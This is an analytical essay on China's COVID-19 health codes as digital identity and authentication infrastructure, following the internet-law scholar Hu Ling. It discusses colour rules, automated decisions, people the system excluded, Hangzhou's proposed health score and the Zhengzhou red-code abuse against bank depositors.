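# Hu Ling on China's health codes and digital identity infrastructure

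## China's health codes and Hu Ling's writing about them

Between February 2020 and December 2022, people in China routinely had to show a health code (健康码) on their phones to enter shops, offices, stations and hospitals. This was a QR code coloured green, yellow or red according to its holder's risk of spreading the coronavirus. Cities and provinces ran the codes, and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent helped to build them.

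Hu Ling (胡凌), a scholar of internet law, wrote about the health codes while they were still in use. He discussed them together with digital identity, the identifiers and records that online systems use to recognise a person. He had taught in Shanghai since 2012, according to Shanghai University of Finance and Economics' *Hu Ling* (2021), which also lists his 2010 paper on online real-name registration. By 2024 he was an associate professor at Peking University, where, according to the university's *Ling Hu*, he studies the internet "as a means of production" and the resulting changes in law.

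### From registration to the checkpoint

People applied for a code through WeChat, an app for messaging, payments and much else, or Alipay, a digital wallet, and they probably had one of the two already. Columbia Political Review's *China Successfully Uses Digital Surveillance to Fight COVID-19* describes how applicants in Hangzhou, the first city to use the system, scanned their faces with their phones, entered an ID number and a mobile number, and answered questions about their health and recent travel. According to Zhong's *China's COVID Apps* (2022), applicants generally had to enter their travel history for the past 14 days, but only some localities, including Beijing, required face recognition. Both apps already required users to register with a real name and a national ID number, so much of the identity check was done before anyone applied for a code.

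Software then set the applicant's answers against other records. The most detailed public list of those records is in the national standards of 29 April 2020, which the analyst Shaun Ee worked through for TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020). Possible sources included:

- diagnosed cases and histories of close contact
- nucleic acid and antibody tests
- temperatures taken at checkpoints
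- the user's own declarations
- data from phones that had stayed too long in an area at risk

An executive at the Shanghai Data Exchange Corporation had also said that the system checked train and plane tickets and used location data from telecom operators. The resulting record was fairly short. It held travel history down to the district or county, symptoms and temperature, test results and an overall risk assessment, along with identifying details such as the person's residential community. The standards gave no guidance on which sources a city should use. Ee, who called the system "extremely opaque", expected each locality to decide for itself.

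Users saw the assessment as a colour. Zhao (2022), in *China's Health Code*, a briefing for the East Asian Institute in Singapore, gives the usual consequences: green let the holder move around, yellow meant seven days of quarantine at home, and red meant fourteen. Zhong, writing later that year, says green signalled good health, yellow possible exposure and red infection. Red probably covered suspected cases as well as confirmed ones, because fourteen days at home is a rule for people who may be infected. In Hangzhou, people with yellow or red codes had to isolate and log their health, and their codes turned green once they met the conditions, according to CEIBS's *国家版“健康码”助力分类有序复工复产* (2020), an article from a Shanghai business school about getting people back to work.

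In the last step, people showed their code at a checkpoint. By 2022, Zhong reports, most establishments and public places required a green code, including airports, shopping malls and hospitals. Other codes were also in use by then. An "itinerary code" (行程码) showed where a phone had connected to the base stations of the three big telecom companies, visitors scanned a "venue code" (场所码) at the entrance, and Shanghai gave each resident a separate code for daily testing.

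Enforcement of the health codes differed sharply by region and even by neighbourhood, according to TechNode's *How Alibaba built China's health code* (2020). Under the national standards, regions set their own risk levels, decided how to respond to them and handled complaints. Ee mentions that when a *Financial Times* reporter returned to Beijing, officials said that the city's app would not do and that the district had its own. A statement such as "yellow meant a week at home" therefore describes the usual rule, which travellers could not count on after crossing a provincial border.

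### The codes from 2020 to 2022

Hangzhou introduced its three-colour health code on 11 February 2020 to let some residents return to work without releasing everyone at once. CEIBS counted ten million visits on the first day. Shenzhen had its own code by mid-February, and more than 200 cities had one by March. Zhao considers the national roll-out largely complete by the end of March.

Central coordination came later. The April standards took fourteen days to draft, while an engineer who knew the process told Ee that a draft normally takes about two years. The standards were meant to make local systems compatible. They described a national platform that would work like a library catalogue, letting one province look up records held by another. Local codes stayed in place, and according to Zhong, the government was still urging localities to recognise one another's codes at the end of 2020.

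The drafters also looked beyond the epidemic and suggested that, from a "long-term" perspective, the health code could become a general medical history code for use in treatment and elderly care. Hangzhou tried to widen the uses of its code in 2020 and drew considerable criticism.

On 12 December 2022, as China was giving up its strict controls, Jin (2022) reported in *Experts Suggest Destroying Privacy-Related Data as China Ditches Health Code* that the code was gradually winding down, and asked specialists what should become of the data. Zheng Lei, a professor of public affairs at Fudan University, wanted the authorities to destroy, seal or fully anonymise test results and venue records, and to return the other data to the departments that had originally held them. Zheng also suggested that people could keep using the code voluntarily, in place of a medical insurance card or as an electronic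 ID for making appointments at libraries, museums and government offices. That suggestion makes sense only if the code already served partly as an identity card, which is the aspect of it that interests Hu.

### What happens in one scan

Several terms in this subject sound alike, but one example of a scan is enough to distinguish them. Suppose a passenger reaches a station gate in 2021, opens Alipay and holds up a green code.

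The code is linked to the passenger's ID number, mobile number and perhaps a scan of their face. Each is an *identifier*, a mark that picks out one person. In *健康码非常态非常用底线不可突破*, an article against making the codes permanent, the legal scholar Liu Deliang lists all three among the data that the codes collected. The identifiers belong to an *account*, the record that a person uses to enter a digital service and to which data about them is attached. Here, it is the passenger's Alipay account, where they open the health code.

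*Authentication* (认证) means checking that a person is who they say they are. *Authorisation* means deciding what an authenticated person may do, in this case whether a passenger may go through the gate. The two can have different results, even though one scan appears to settle both. A passenger with a yellow code may be who they claim to be and still have to turn back. Someone who has borrowed a friend's phone may get through on a green code if the guard looks only at the colour. That person has been authorised without being authenticated, on the strength of checks that the friend passed at registration.

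The station did not need to run those checks itself because it relied on an *authentication infrastructure*, meaning shared databases, accounts and checkpoints that many services use to authenticate people. Wang (2024), in *Contextualizing Personal Information*, uses the same phrase for a system that China's Ministry of Public Security developed for proving identity online, and describes three levels of credential. The base level consists of documents that the state issues by law, such as ID cards and passports. The middle level consists of electronic certificates from licensed third parties. The top level consists of credentials that businesses issue to their own customers, such as bank accounts, mobile numbers, WeChat IDs and Alipay numbers. In these terms, the passenger at the gate shows a top-level credential whose value depends on the base level, because the phone number and the Alipay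 account are both tied to an ID card. Wang also groups health codes with earlier Chinese identity systems, including personnel files, household registration and real-name rules for the internet. This independently supports treating the codes as identity systems, although Wang mentions them only in passing.

In 2022 Beijing announced plans to link its public transport system to the health code system, so that boarding would trigger a check of the passenger's status. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University, objected on the social network Weibo that officials would then have face recognition, health status and travel history linked, with no adequate law to govern the combination. Zhong reports that her comments disappeared from Weibo within a day.

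### Hu's thesis and the texts that carry it

Writing after China's health codes had been in daily use for more than two years, Liu complained that their legal nature was still hard to determine and that no national authority had formally defined them. He considered the codes a temporary emergency measure that should stop once the epidemic was under control.

Judging by the title of his article on health codes and his other writings, Hu sees the codes as one stage in the rise of an authentication infrastructure. Digital services and modern government both deal with very large numbers of people who move around constantly, and both need an efficient way to establish who each person is and what that person is entitled to do. Phone numbers, faces and QR codes have each met this need for a while. On this view, the epidemic prompted the health code, but the need existed before it and would remain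 afterwards. Hu and Liu therefore disagree on substance. If the code was an emergency measure, its role ended in December 2022, whereas on Hu's reading we should expect something else to identify people in its place.

Four texts are most directly relevant to the argument. The central one is 健康码、数字身份与认证基础设施的兴起 ("Health Codes, Digital Identity and the Rise of Authentication Infrastructure"), which appeared in the second issue of *China Law Review* in 2021. Only one of the four, an interview from 2024, is readily available in full, so the account of Hu's thesis above is a reconstruction that relies on the three texts other than the 2021 paper.

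The closest in time is Hu's *刷脸* (March 2021), an article on face recognition whose title is the everyday Chinese expression for paying or signing in with one's face. Hu argues in its abstract that face scanning is a legal institution of identity that authenticates a person and opens an account that leads into cyberspace. He says it shifts the power to authenticate from many scattered parties to a centre, and separates identifying information from the object that used to carry it, such as a printed card. The risks he names include discrimination and the automatic merging of personal information. The abstract does not mention health codes, but one can readily infer that much of its argument applies to a QR code tied to an ID number.

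The book *数字架构与法律* ("Digital Architecture and Law", 2024) sets identity within a general theory of the internet. By "architecture" Hu means the technical design of a digital system, an idea he takes from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and had already developed in *论赛博空间的架构及其法律意蕴* (胡, 2018). In Lessig's work, architecture regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. According to Sharma's review of *数字架构与法律*, Hu adds that the same design also organises production and extracts economic value through accounts, pools of data, algorithms and scoring systems. Hu also proposes that the state provide a single digital identity, which would weaken large platforms' hold over their users.

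The interview, *“网号网证”要来了,会怎样*, appeared in the magazine Nanfengchuang (南风窗) in August 2024. It was prompted by a draft regulation for a "net number" and "net certificate" (网号, 网证), a state-issued identifier and credential that let people prove their identity online without showing an ID number. Hu explains that checking someone's identity is fundamentally a way of proving a "qualification" (资质) that the person holds, such as membership of a group with certain rights. He calls the new service public infrastructure and warns against expecting any method of authentication to be final. He lists QR codes alongside ID cards, phone numbers, faces and fingerprints as basic identifiers of the past decade or so, but does not say which QR codes he means. The health code is an obvious candidate, but payment codes were in use across China well before 2020, and the interview does not discuss health codes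 directly.

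## The health code as a way of authenticating people

Hu's view of the health code depends on what he thinks an identity check is for. He explained this most fully in his 2024 interview and more briefly in the abstract of *刷脸*, his 2021 article on face recognition. The argument below is a reconstruction from those two texts, and extending it from faces and phone numbers to health codes is an inference.

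In the interview, Hu starts with communities that had to keep order on their territory and share out limited resources. These communities gave each member a fixed status with rights and duties, and checking someone's identity meant checking that status. An identity record therefore describes a relationship between a person and an organisation. Hu gives the everyday example of a tourist attraction that asks for ID to limit visitor numbers and stop ticket touts. The staff only need to know that the visitor is the person who booked.

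Hu's next premise concerns the cost of checking who people are. A small organisation whose members stay put can do this itself. It is harder for a platform with tens of millions of users, whose business depends on recognising the same user each time even if it allows pseudonyms, and for a state with a mobile population. Hu argues that once organisations can no longer afford to check so many people on the move, society needs a public service that lets people prove who they are wherever they go.

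The health code fits both premises. A green code qualified a person to enter, and no shop could have investigated its customers' recent travel. The code also had to establish whose risk it was showing, because a colour that wasn't tied to a particular person would have been useless for controlling an epidemic. Yiran Zhao (2020), in *When Health Code becomes Health Gradient*, writes that the government platform first obtained a name, an ID number and a phone number, and showed a colour only after it had validated the person's identity.

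### How the phone number became the common identifier

The phone number was already a widely shared identifier in China before the epidemic. The Cybersecurity Law and other statutes require online services to ask users for their real identities, and for a long time most services did this through the phone number. Hu explains that people must buy a number under their real name, so the telecom operator knows who they are. Another company can text a code to that number and rely on the operator's record without seeing an ID card.

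Hu says that Chinese online services have basically developed around this system. The accounts of the largest apps serve a similar purpose, since people can use them to log in to other companies' services. In both cases, an identifier of limited value became a general one. The health code benefited from both, because it used phone numbers and ran inside WeChat and Alipay, where hundreds of millions of people already had real-name accounts. This probably helps explain how Hangzhou could introduce a code so quickly.

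Phone numbers have weaknesses as proof of identity. A texted code shows only that somebody has access to the number, and criminals can intercept the code with a fake base station. Hu also describes fraud gangs that buy ID cards, phone numbers and bank cards from elderly people and women left behind in villages, then open accounts in their names. Many children have no phone number. A health code that relied on phone numbers would have had some of these weaknesses unless the city added another check, such as a face scan.

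The police had been working on a stronger method. According to Wang, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security launched the Cyber Trusted Identity system, or CTID, in 2013 so that people could use their ID cards online. It reached the public through Alipay in 2018, with face recognition as part of issuing an electronic credential. Wang also writes that local experiments such as the health codes relied on CTID as their underlying identity system. If so, the codes drew on an authentication infrastructure older than the epidemic, which would be close to direct evidence for Hu's argument. However, Wang is describing several programmes at once, including the social credit system, and does not trace how any particular city's health code verified its users.

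### From the face to the QR code

The abstract of *刷脸* makes its argument about face scanning in four steps, which apply to the health code with varying success.

Hu begins by calling face scanning a legal institution of identity. Faces have always let acquaintances recognise one another. A scan extends that function by opening an account in cyberspace and giving access to whatever the account entitles its holder to. Lao Dongyan, in *“人脸识别第一案”判决的法理分析* (2022), analyses a dispute over a change of identifier. In April 2019 Guo Bing paid a Hangzhou safari park 1,360 yuan for an annual pass for two, and registered with fingerprints and photographs. The park then replaced its fingerprint gates with face recognition and told passholders that they could not enter normally without registering their faces. Guo sued. The first court awarded him 1,038 yuan and ordered the park to delete his facial data,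 but rejected his other claims.

Guo's pass was still paid up, but the park had changed the identifier that linked him to it, and he could not easily use the pass without the new one. Similarly, someone with a valid train ticket also needed a health code to reach the train.

Unlike a face, which belongs to one person, a QR code can appear on anybody's phone. In his interview, Hu says that a digital credential has two functions, one for people to read and one for machines to check against a database. He was talking about the state's new identity app, but the health code had both functions too. Guards could read the colour and scanners could read the square pattern, so a guard who relied on the colour alone was using the code only as a permit.

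Hu then argues that face scanning shifts power by moving authentication from a distributed process to a centralised one. Any clerk can compare an ID card's photograph with the person holding it, but a clerk at a face scanner depends on whoever runs the database. The guard at a health checkpoint was in the same position, because a system outside the guard's control set the health code's colour.

It is less clear where control was centralised. Sun and Wang (2022), in *Governing with health code*, treat the code as a new social infrastructure that helped to standardise China's data systems, which broadly supports Hu's account. But cities and provinces ran the codes, and in July 2020, after the national standards had appeared, TechNode still described a patchwork of local systems. Control moved away from the doorway, but mostly to cities and provinces rather than to the national government.

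In *数字社会身份管理的现状、问题及对策* (2024), the engineers Yu Rui, Deng Chen and colleagues recommend a hybrid identity system for China, with centralised management and distributed authentication. One body can keep the register while many others carry out the checks, so both may have power over authentication. Hu's abstract does not distinguish between these two roles.

In the third step, the information used for checking separates from its physical carrier. The health code illustrates this even better than the face does. Zhao Litao points out that it replaced handwritten health declarations and printed permits for work and travel. An official who wants to cancel a printed permit must take it back or warn staff at every checkpoint, because the permit carries its own information. A health code displays a record held elsewhere, so the authorities could change its colour overnight without the holder doing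 anything, and staff at every checkpoint would see the new colour the next morning.

The automatic integration of personal information comes last, and Hu treats it as the main risk behind face scanning. In *Shua Lian* (2021), he also warns of discrimination and "alienation" (异化), a word that appears in the Chinese text but not in the English abstract. He does not explain the word there. It may mean that people come to face their own data as an outside force, as someone might when their health code turns red overnight.

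The health code worked by integrating data from separate databases. The *Pearl River Times* reported in *如何让健康码越“长大”越“健康”* (June 2020) that the systems also drew on payment data, and that connecting more databases made assessments more accurate. Zhang Ying and Ma Yingying's Peking University teaching case, *健康码* (2023), credits this integration with making epidemic control more precise. Integration also created the risk that Hu identified, so a city could not remove that risk without making its code less accurate.

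Hu sounded less worried in a 2024 interview. He said that companies were already combining people's scattered online activity before the state proposed a net number, and that digital production inherently needs this. He also suggested that most people may not care much how others use particular kinds of identity data. Public anger in 2020 at Hangzhou's plan for a permanent health score is evidence against that, at least where officials reuse data for a new purpose.

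Hu also compared the state's identity service to a border post, where officers check a passport and record the time of entry but do not follow travellers around the country. By that standard, the health code always did more than authenticate people, because their movements helped determine the colour of their code.

### Grid and network

At the end of the abstract of *刷脸*, Hu names two ideal types of governance, grid (网格) and network (网络). Ideal types are simplified models used for comparison with real cases. He presents the pair as an application and extension of "context theory", which is probably the idea that the acceptable uses of personal information depend on the setting.

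The abstract does not define "grid" or "network", but the interview suggests what they may mean. In Chinese local government, a grid is a small area, often part of a neighbourhood, with staff who are responsible for it. This resembles the early communities Hu describes, which identified their members to keep a particular territory safe. A network would then be closer to his mobile society, in which people carry their accounts from one service to another and need to authenticate themselves wherever they go.

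If this is right, the health code belonged to both the grid and the network. A residential compound that used the code to control its gate was acting as a grid, and the code's record included the holder's residential community. A passenger who showed the same code at a station in another city was relying on a network. The two often worked badly together. When a district insisted on its own app, a traveller whose code had been accepted that morning had to be authenticated again.

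The table compares the health code with three older identifiers. It draws on Wang's account of who issues each credential and Hu's account of the phone number. The entries for faces and health codes are based on the cases above.

| Identifier | Who issues it | Who checks it | Where the record sits | What else it can open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical ID card | The state | Clerks, guards and card readers | On the card and in police databases | Phone numbers, bank accounts, train travel |
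| Real-name phone number | A telecom operator, after an ID check | Online services, usually by texting a code | With the operator | Most online accounts |
| Face | Nobody, though an organisation must enrol it | Cameras and software | In a device, a company's database or a state database | Accounts, payments, gates |
| Health code | A city or province, through an app | Guards and scanners at entrances | In local government systems and the databases they consult | Transport and buildings, plus other public services in some cities |

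Each identifier in the lower rows depends on the one in the top row. The operator needs an ID card to register a phone number, and a face scan proves a legal identity only if somebody has linked the face to an official record. The health code needed the ID number and usually the phone number too. It was the most dependent of the four identifiers, which matters for deciding whether it was an identity system in its own right.

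### What the 2025 rules on face recognition changed

Organisations continued to use facial recognition to verify people after the health code ended. The Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 1 June 2025. An organisation may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone if another method would serve the same purpose. It must also offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to people who refuse. Under these rules, the safari park would have had to give Guo another way to enter.

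The measures also affect the centralisation that Hu described. Face data must stay on the recognition device unless the law provides otherwise or the person separately agrees to have it sent over the internet, which makes it harder for companies to build large central collections. But the rules also encourage organisations to verify faces through state channels, including the national population database and the new identity service. A hotel or gym that follows this advice will hold less data about its customers and rely more on the state to recognise them.

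### The codes in Guangzhou and Shanghai

Within months, several cities had found uses for their health codes that were unrelated to infection, as we would expect if the code was partly an identity card. In June 2020, the *Pearl River Times* reported that Hangzhou had already linked its code to electronic health cards and social security cards. Guangzhou intended its Suikang code (穗康码), which ran on WeChat, to serve as real-name electronic proof of identity that residents would generate once and that would remain valid long-term. Shanghai described its Suishen code (随申码) as a portable service code that would provide data services to residents and businesses.

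Guangzhou's plan is the best evidence for Hu's reading. A long-term proof of identity is useful whether or not its holder has been near a sick person, so the city evidently saw the identity check as valuable in itself. Shanghai's code is weaker evidence. Any service code has to identify its user, but the stated aim was to deliver services, and the code also covered businesses, so it was more than a personal ID.

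The report describes what the two cities planned in mid-2020 but doesn't show that people used the codes as ID. *健康码的常态化治理* (2022), by Huang Rong, Gu Lianglie and Lu Wu, found that health codes were still becoming routine and extending beyond their original purpose. It proposed that each new use should be legitimate, necessary and proportionate to the interests at stake. That test would be harder to meet for Guangzhou's plan than for an epidemic checkpoint, because a city can create an electronic ID in other ways.

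### Whether a temporary permit can be an identity system

Many people thought the codes should have no such future. Ren Xianliang, a member of the National People's Congress, argued in 2020 that the public had given up some rights over personal information temporarily and within limits, and that after the epidemic the authorities should seal the data, destroy it or return control to the people. In 2022, Liu added that the emergency measure should end because the code collected sensitive data and restricted people's freedom of movement.

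This can support a serious objection to Hu, which is that the health code was too closely tied to one purpose to count as an identity system. A cinema ticket may have a name on it, but that doesn't make the cinema an identity system. An ID card outlives any particular reason for showing it, whereas the health code ended when its main reason disappeared. China announced the end of the itinerary code in early December 2022, according to Asia Times' *China digitizing health care up and beyond Covid-19*, and the health code was winding down within days.

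For almost three years, the health code linked people to official records and let thousands of separate organisations rely on the result. It worked as authentication infrastructure even though it was temporary, so the part of the objection based on how long it lasted fails. The ID numbers, real-name phone numbers and app accounts on which the code depended outlasted it, and a national identity service followed in 2025.

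But the objection does narrow Hu's claim. There is good evidence that the health code used an authentication infrastructure on an enormous scale and connected more databases to it, but much weaker evidence that the code itself became a basic identifier comparable to the phone number. Showing that would require evidence that many people in Guangzhou, Shanghai or elsewhere kept using their codes to prove their identity after the epidemic controls ended.

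Hu could reply that no identifier is permanent, as he says in the interview. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory rather hard to disprove, because the theory fits whether a code survives or gives way to another. His claim about the underlying need is easier to test, and the result is mixed. Most shops stopped checking their customers altogether once the controls ended, so the need there was temporary. It persisted online, where the law still required real names and companies still wanted to recognise their users.

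## Sorting people by colour and the rules for automated decisions

After a health code system had identified someone, software assigned them a colour that determined where they could go. This was an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person that software makes by applying rules to data. In its provisional measures of November 2021, Chongqing's epidemic control office defined the city's code as one generated automatically by big-data analysis.

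The rules for assigning colours look much like legal rules, because each attaches a consequence to a condition and covers everyone who meets it. In September 2022, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai updates rules for health code colors* (2022), red codes went to people who had tested positive, their close contacts, the contacts of those contacts and arrivals from high-risk regions, among others. Yellow codes went to discharged patients still in quarantine at home, people flagged by data from other provinces, and anyone who had missed the city's mass testing. The rule on missed tests even worked as a penalty. Residents who skipped a round might be healthy, but the yellow code gave them a strong reason to attend the next one.

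A red code took effect at once and its holder had to challenge it from home, whereas in ordinary law someone accused of an offence can usually contest the accusation before any punishment starts. Thornton (2023) points out in *Grid Meets Web* that no law clearly obliged anyone to download a code, although the checkpoints left people little choice. Officials could also change the rule by changing the software. In Suzhou, engineers from Alibaba's cloud business altered the algorithm at the request of local officials, who could then mark eight million migrant workers as "provisionally safe" and withdraw that status fairly easily.

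### Hu on algorithms as rules

In *Recommendation Algorithm as Rule*, Hu (2023) considers how algorithms become rules in a different setting, the systems that choose which goods, videos or news a user sees. According to the abstract, algorithms in the digital economy mainly help the factors of production circulate. Hu divides them into productive and auxiliary algorithms, and considers the auxiliary ones closer to public infrastructure. Presumably a feed that matches buyers with goods would be productive, and a system that checks whether sellers are genuine would be auxiliary.

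Hu argues that the need to turn algorithms into rules grows as platforms become more complex and take on more responsibility. The extent of this change depends partly on a contracting-out relation (发包制) between regulators and platform companies. In Chinese writing on government, the term usually means that a higher authority assigns a task and holds the recipient responsible for the result, but lets the recipient decide much of the method. A company in that position has good reason to write its duties into its software.

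Extending this to health codes is an inference, but the codes fit the auxiliary type quite well. They sold nothing themselves, but they let employees return to work and customers to shops. The contracting-out relation may also explain why the rules might be too strict. Beijing punished local leaders for outbreaks, and an official who expects punishment for a missed infection but not for a needless quarantine will tend to write rules that cover too many people.

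The comparison has limits because the stakes were very different. A shop that an algorithm ranks too low loses some customers, whereas a person with a red code could be confined at home for two weeks. If the health code was public infrastructure, its users needed stronger protection than a platform's sellers do.

### Whether the codes worked

There is good quantitative evidence that the codes helped people move around again. Xiao (2021), in *The Value of Big Data in a Pandemic*, compared 322 Chinese cities that introduced codes at different times. Before cities launched their codes, they showed no distinctive trend in infections or economic activity. Four weeks after the launch, their greenhouse gas emissions, which Xiao uses as a daily measure of economic activity, had risen by 24% relative to the comparison cities, and growth in local infections had dropped significantly.

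A city might have launched its code because it was about to reopen anyway. Xiao therefore controlled for population movement and each city's official emergency level, and separately used the spread of digital finance in 2018 to predict which cities would launch early. The results were similar. Cities where digital finance was popular may have had other advantages, such as more jobs that people could do from home, but the effect is probably real because it appeared in all these checks.

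Xiao then built a model of the epidemic and the economy, in which the codes saved around 200,000 lives and 0.5% of GDP in 2020. These totals depend on the model's assumptions and are much less certain than the comparison between cities. The codes detected an estimated 53% of infections, so a green code was far from a guarantee of health.

In one simulation, Xiao let only the user see the warning, as in the anonymous system that Apple and Google developed, and assumed that 40% of those warned would isolate themselves. Deaths rose by 16,000 and the economic benefit shrank by 65%. On these figures, much of the benefit came from letting guards and shopkeepers see the colour and turn people away, which is also why a wrong colour was so harmful.

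### Wrong data and badly drawn rules

Some of the data was wrong because users made up answers or left things out. Chuncheng Liu's *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2021) reports 38 interviews with users from 15 provinces, carried out between April and June 2020. Lingling had to register with four systems while travelling in April and eventually filled in random answers. Lisha, a law student with a chronic cough, didn't report it because she doubted that the software could tell it from COVID-19. Liu recruited most of the interviewees through acquaintances and social media. Their average age was 29 and nearly all had green codes, so the study is a better guide to how people dealt with the codes than to how often the colours were wrong.

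In March 2020, Qiangzi, a student in Tianjin, scanned in at his residential compound and his health code turned red. The inspector refused to let him in, so he jumped over the wall and phoned the helpline. The operator could file an appeal but could not tell him what was wrong. At two in the morning the code turned green again. He never received an explanation, so nobody could tell whether the problem was bad data in his record or the rule itself.

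When an outbreak began in Heihe, a city in the north-east, the provincial government of Heilongjiang gave yellow codes to everyone with Heihe household registration. Zhang and Rafiq (2023), in *Governing through big data*, point out that this included people who lived or worked elsewhere. Their registration data may have been accurate, but the rule wrongly treated a person's official home as evidence of where they had recently been.

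Fujian had the same problem in March 2022. Zhang Hongpeng (2022), a reporter there, describes residents whose codes changed because they were registered in a risk area or had once lived in one, although they had not been there in the past 14 days. The province had deliberately coloured people with a "potential" connection to cases in advance because the Omicron variant spread so quickly. Its officials accepted more false alarms to act faster. That can be a reasonable choice during an outbreak if people can get wrong codes corrected quickly.

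### Discretion at the checkpoint

Local staff often ignored the code's colour. Runze, a journalist whom Chuncheng Liu interviewed, spent the lockdown in a city near Wuhan, and his code turned green after a month's quarantine. Local officials told him that "big data" had produced the green code, but that whether he could go out depended on local policy. They kept him at home for another two weeks. Yuejin, a retired teacher, drove from Harbin to Qingdao with green codes from both cities, but neighbours noticed his Harbin number plate and the community government ordered him to quarantine anyway.

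Staff could be lenient too. An inspector in Qiangzi's neighbourhood waved through residents he knew, and at one compound in Shanghai speaking the local dialect was enough to get in. Some restaurants checked only one person in a group. One film director, Junzi, who had travelled to more than ten cities, had the impression that the code was useless in 95% of the places he visited. Such lax checks help to explain why people used screenshots of old green codes and at least one fake app appeared.

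Discretion sometimes corrected the system's faults, so removing all human judgement from the checkpoint would be a mistake. One community government, for example, issued paper certificates to elderly people who could not use the app, although subway staff refused the one Lisha's grandmother showed them and accepted only the health code. But discretion also let staff treat people from Hubei with suspicion and people with the right accent kindly, for reasons that had little to do with infection.

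### People without a colour

Some people never received a colour. Zhang and Rafiq base their study on three months of fieldwork in Shanghai between October 2020 and January 2021, mostly at a centre for homeless people. Zhang spent 40 hours observing there and interviewed fifteen homeless migrants and three social workers. The researchers also interviewed two engineers who had worked on the health code.

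Many of the homeless migrants had lost their ID cards or had them stolen, and they could not register for a code without one. To replace a card in Shanghai, they needed proof of residence, which people sleeping on the streets could not provide. Phones were also hard to keep. Weiguo's was stolen before the lockdown, and he could not afford another until April. He also got a new number then, and his old one no longer identified him. Yifan managed to apply for a code but had to invent an address because the form required one.

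People without a code lost work, since even casual jobs that had once been loosely regulated now required one. An engineer at Alibaba said that some people "just didn't exist in our data sets" and thought that later revisions could include more of them. The engineer was partly right, because a city could accept a shelter as an address. But we cannot tell from twenty interviews at and around one centre how many people the code missed nationally.

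The government let people who struggled with smartphones show an ID card or a health certificate instead, according to the National Health Commission's *China's health authorities urge universal health code recognition* (2020). That would help an elderly person who carried their card, but not somebody who had lost it. The case of the homeless migrants supports Hu's view of the code as a system of authentication, because they failed the identity check before anyone had assessed their health.

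### Hangzhou's health score

In late May 2020 Hangzhou's health commission proposed extending the code well beyond infection control. The *Pearl River Times* reported that the city would add electronic medical records, check-up results and lifestyle data. A person's health indicators would determine the shade of a graded code, and a "personal health index" would rank residents.

People immediately objected to the proposal because they feared further intrusion into their private lives and disliked the idea of a public ranking. They had a strong case, since a red code for an infected passenger protects the other people on the train, but someone who exercises too little doesn't endanger them. The city would have kept the emergency system without the reason that had justified it. At least Hangzhou announced its plan, so people could object before anyone received a score.

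### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, and depositors began travelling to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. In June many found that their health codes had turned red without any announcement from Zhengzhou officials, although they had no known contact with the virus.

The city's discipline inspectors published their findings on 22 June. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had arrived in the city and scanned a venue code, while the other 871 were elsewhere. Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022) reports that those 871 had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that other people sent them.

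Feng Xianbin, who ran the social governance department of the city's epidemic command centre, made the decision with his deputy, Zhang Linlin. Feng was also a senior official in the Communist Party commission responsible for the police and courts. They told two officials and a manager at a city data company to carry it out. Feng lost his posts in the Party and the government, and Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion. The other three received demerits, one of them serious.

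The inspectors did not explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer records. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, a depositor said that four relatives on her household registration had also received red codes. If she was right, someone may have combined bank records with household records, the kind of merging Hu warned about in his article on face recognition. Chen Zhi, a lawyer, told the magazine that the punishments were internal to the Party and that legal liability was still unresolved.

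Caixin's *Graft Busters to Investigate After More Reports of Health Code App Abuses in Henan* (2022) mentions similar complaints from property owners involved in a protest. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that in July, depositors in several provinces found their codes red again, on a day when about 400 of them reportedly planned to gather in Zhengzhou. The city blamed a system upgrade. Some codes turned green within minutes of a call to the city's hotline, which would fit either a technical fault or a deliberate order that officials quickly withdrew.

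Accurate identification made the abuse in June possible. Zhengzhou's officials wanted to keep particular protesters away, and they could use the health code to find them because it tied each scan to a name and an ID number. They could not have picked out a bank's customers with an anonymous warning system. Accurate identification had also let Hangzhou's workers return to their offices in 2020.

### What each remedy would fix

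Publishing the rules helps mainly when the rules themselves are flawed, because people can then point out the flaws. Fujian published seven grounds for a red code and nine for a yellow one, so residents could challenge specific rules. Publication would not have helped Qiangzi, who needed to know what the system had recorded about him.

People whose data is wrong need an explanation and a quick appeal. Su Weide, another reporter in Fujian, describes a button beside the red code that showed the reason for it. People with a mistaken yellow code could ask neighbourhood staff to investigate. The local epidemic office then stamped the request and sent it to the province. They could also take two tests at least 24 hours apart within three days, or wait two weeks. Testing was probably the best route for most people, because testing negative cleared them without anyone having to find the faulty record.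 According to City News Service's *What to do about a wrongly colored health code?* (2022), people in Shanghai could see the reason in an app and appeal there or by phone, but had to supply detailed documents. Appeals through the neighbourhood offered less protection against biased local staff, because those staff might be the ones investigating.

Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, requires automated decisions to be transparent and their results to be fair. When a decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person may demand an explanation and may refuse a decision made by software alone. A red code surely had such an effect. Refusing it should mean that a human reviews the case, though it would not set an infected person free. A review would help when the data were wrong and, if the reviewer could make exceptions, when the rules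 were bad. It would have done little for Runze, because officials overruled his green code.

Health code apps lagged behind the law's general principles. Xiaohan Zhang notes in *Decoding China's COVID-19 Health Code Apps* (2022) that the law lets authorities collect data without consent in a health emergency but still requires them to disclose how they use it. In October 2021, just before the law took effect, fifteen health code apps had no privacy notice. Some provinces then copied Shanghai's notice, including the date.

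Deleting data limits what officials can do with it later. In *The Abuse of Red Health Codes*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese reporting, Lao Dongyan proposes deleting data one month after it is collected. The law requires the shortest necessary storage period, but Xiaohan Zhang found that most provinces and cities had set no specific limit. A one-month limit would have made a permanent health score harder to build, but it would not have stopped Zhengzhou's officials, who used new scans and a customer list from outside the health system.

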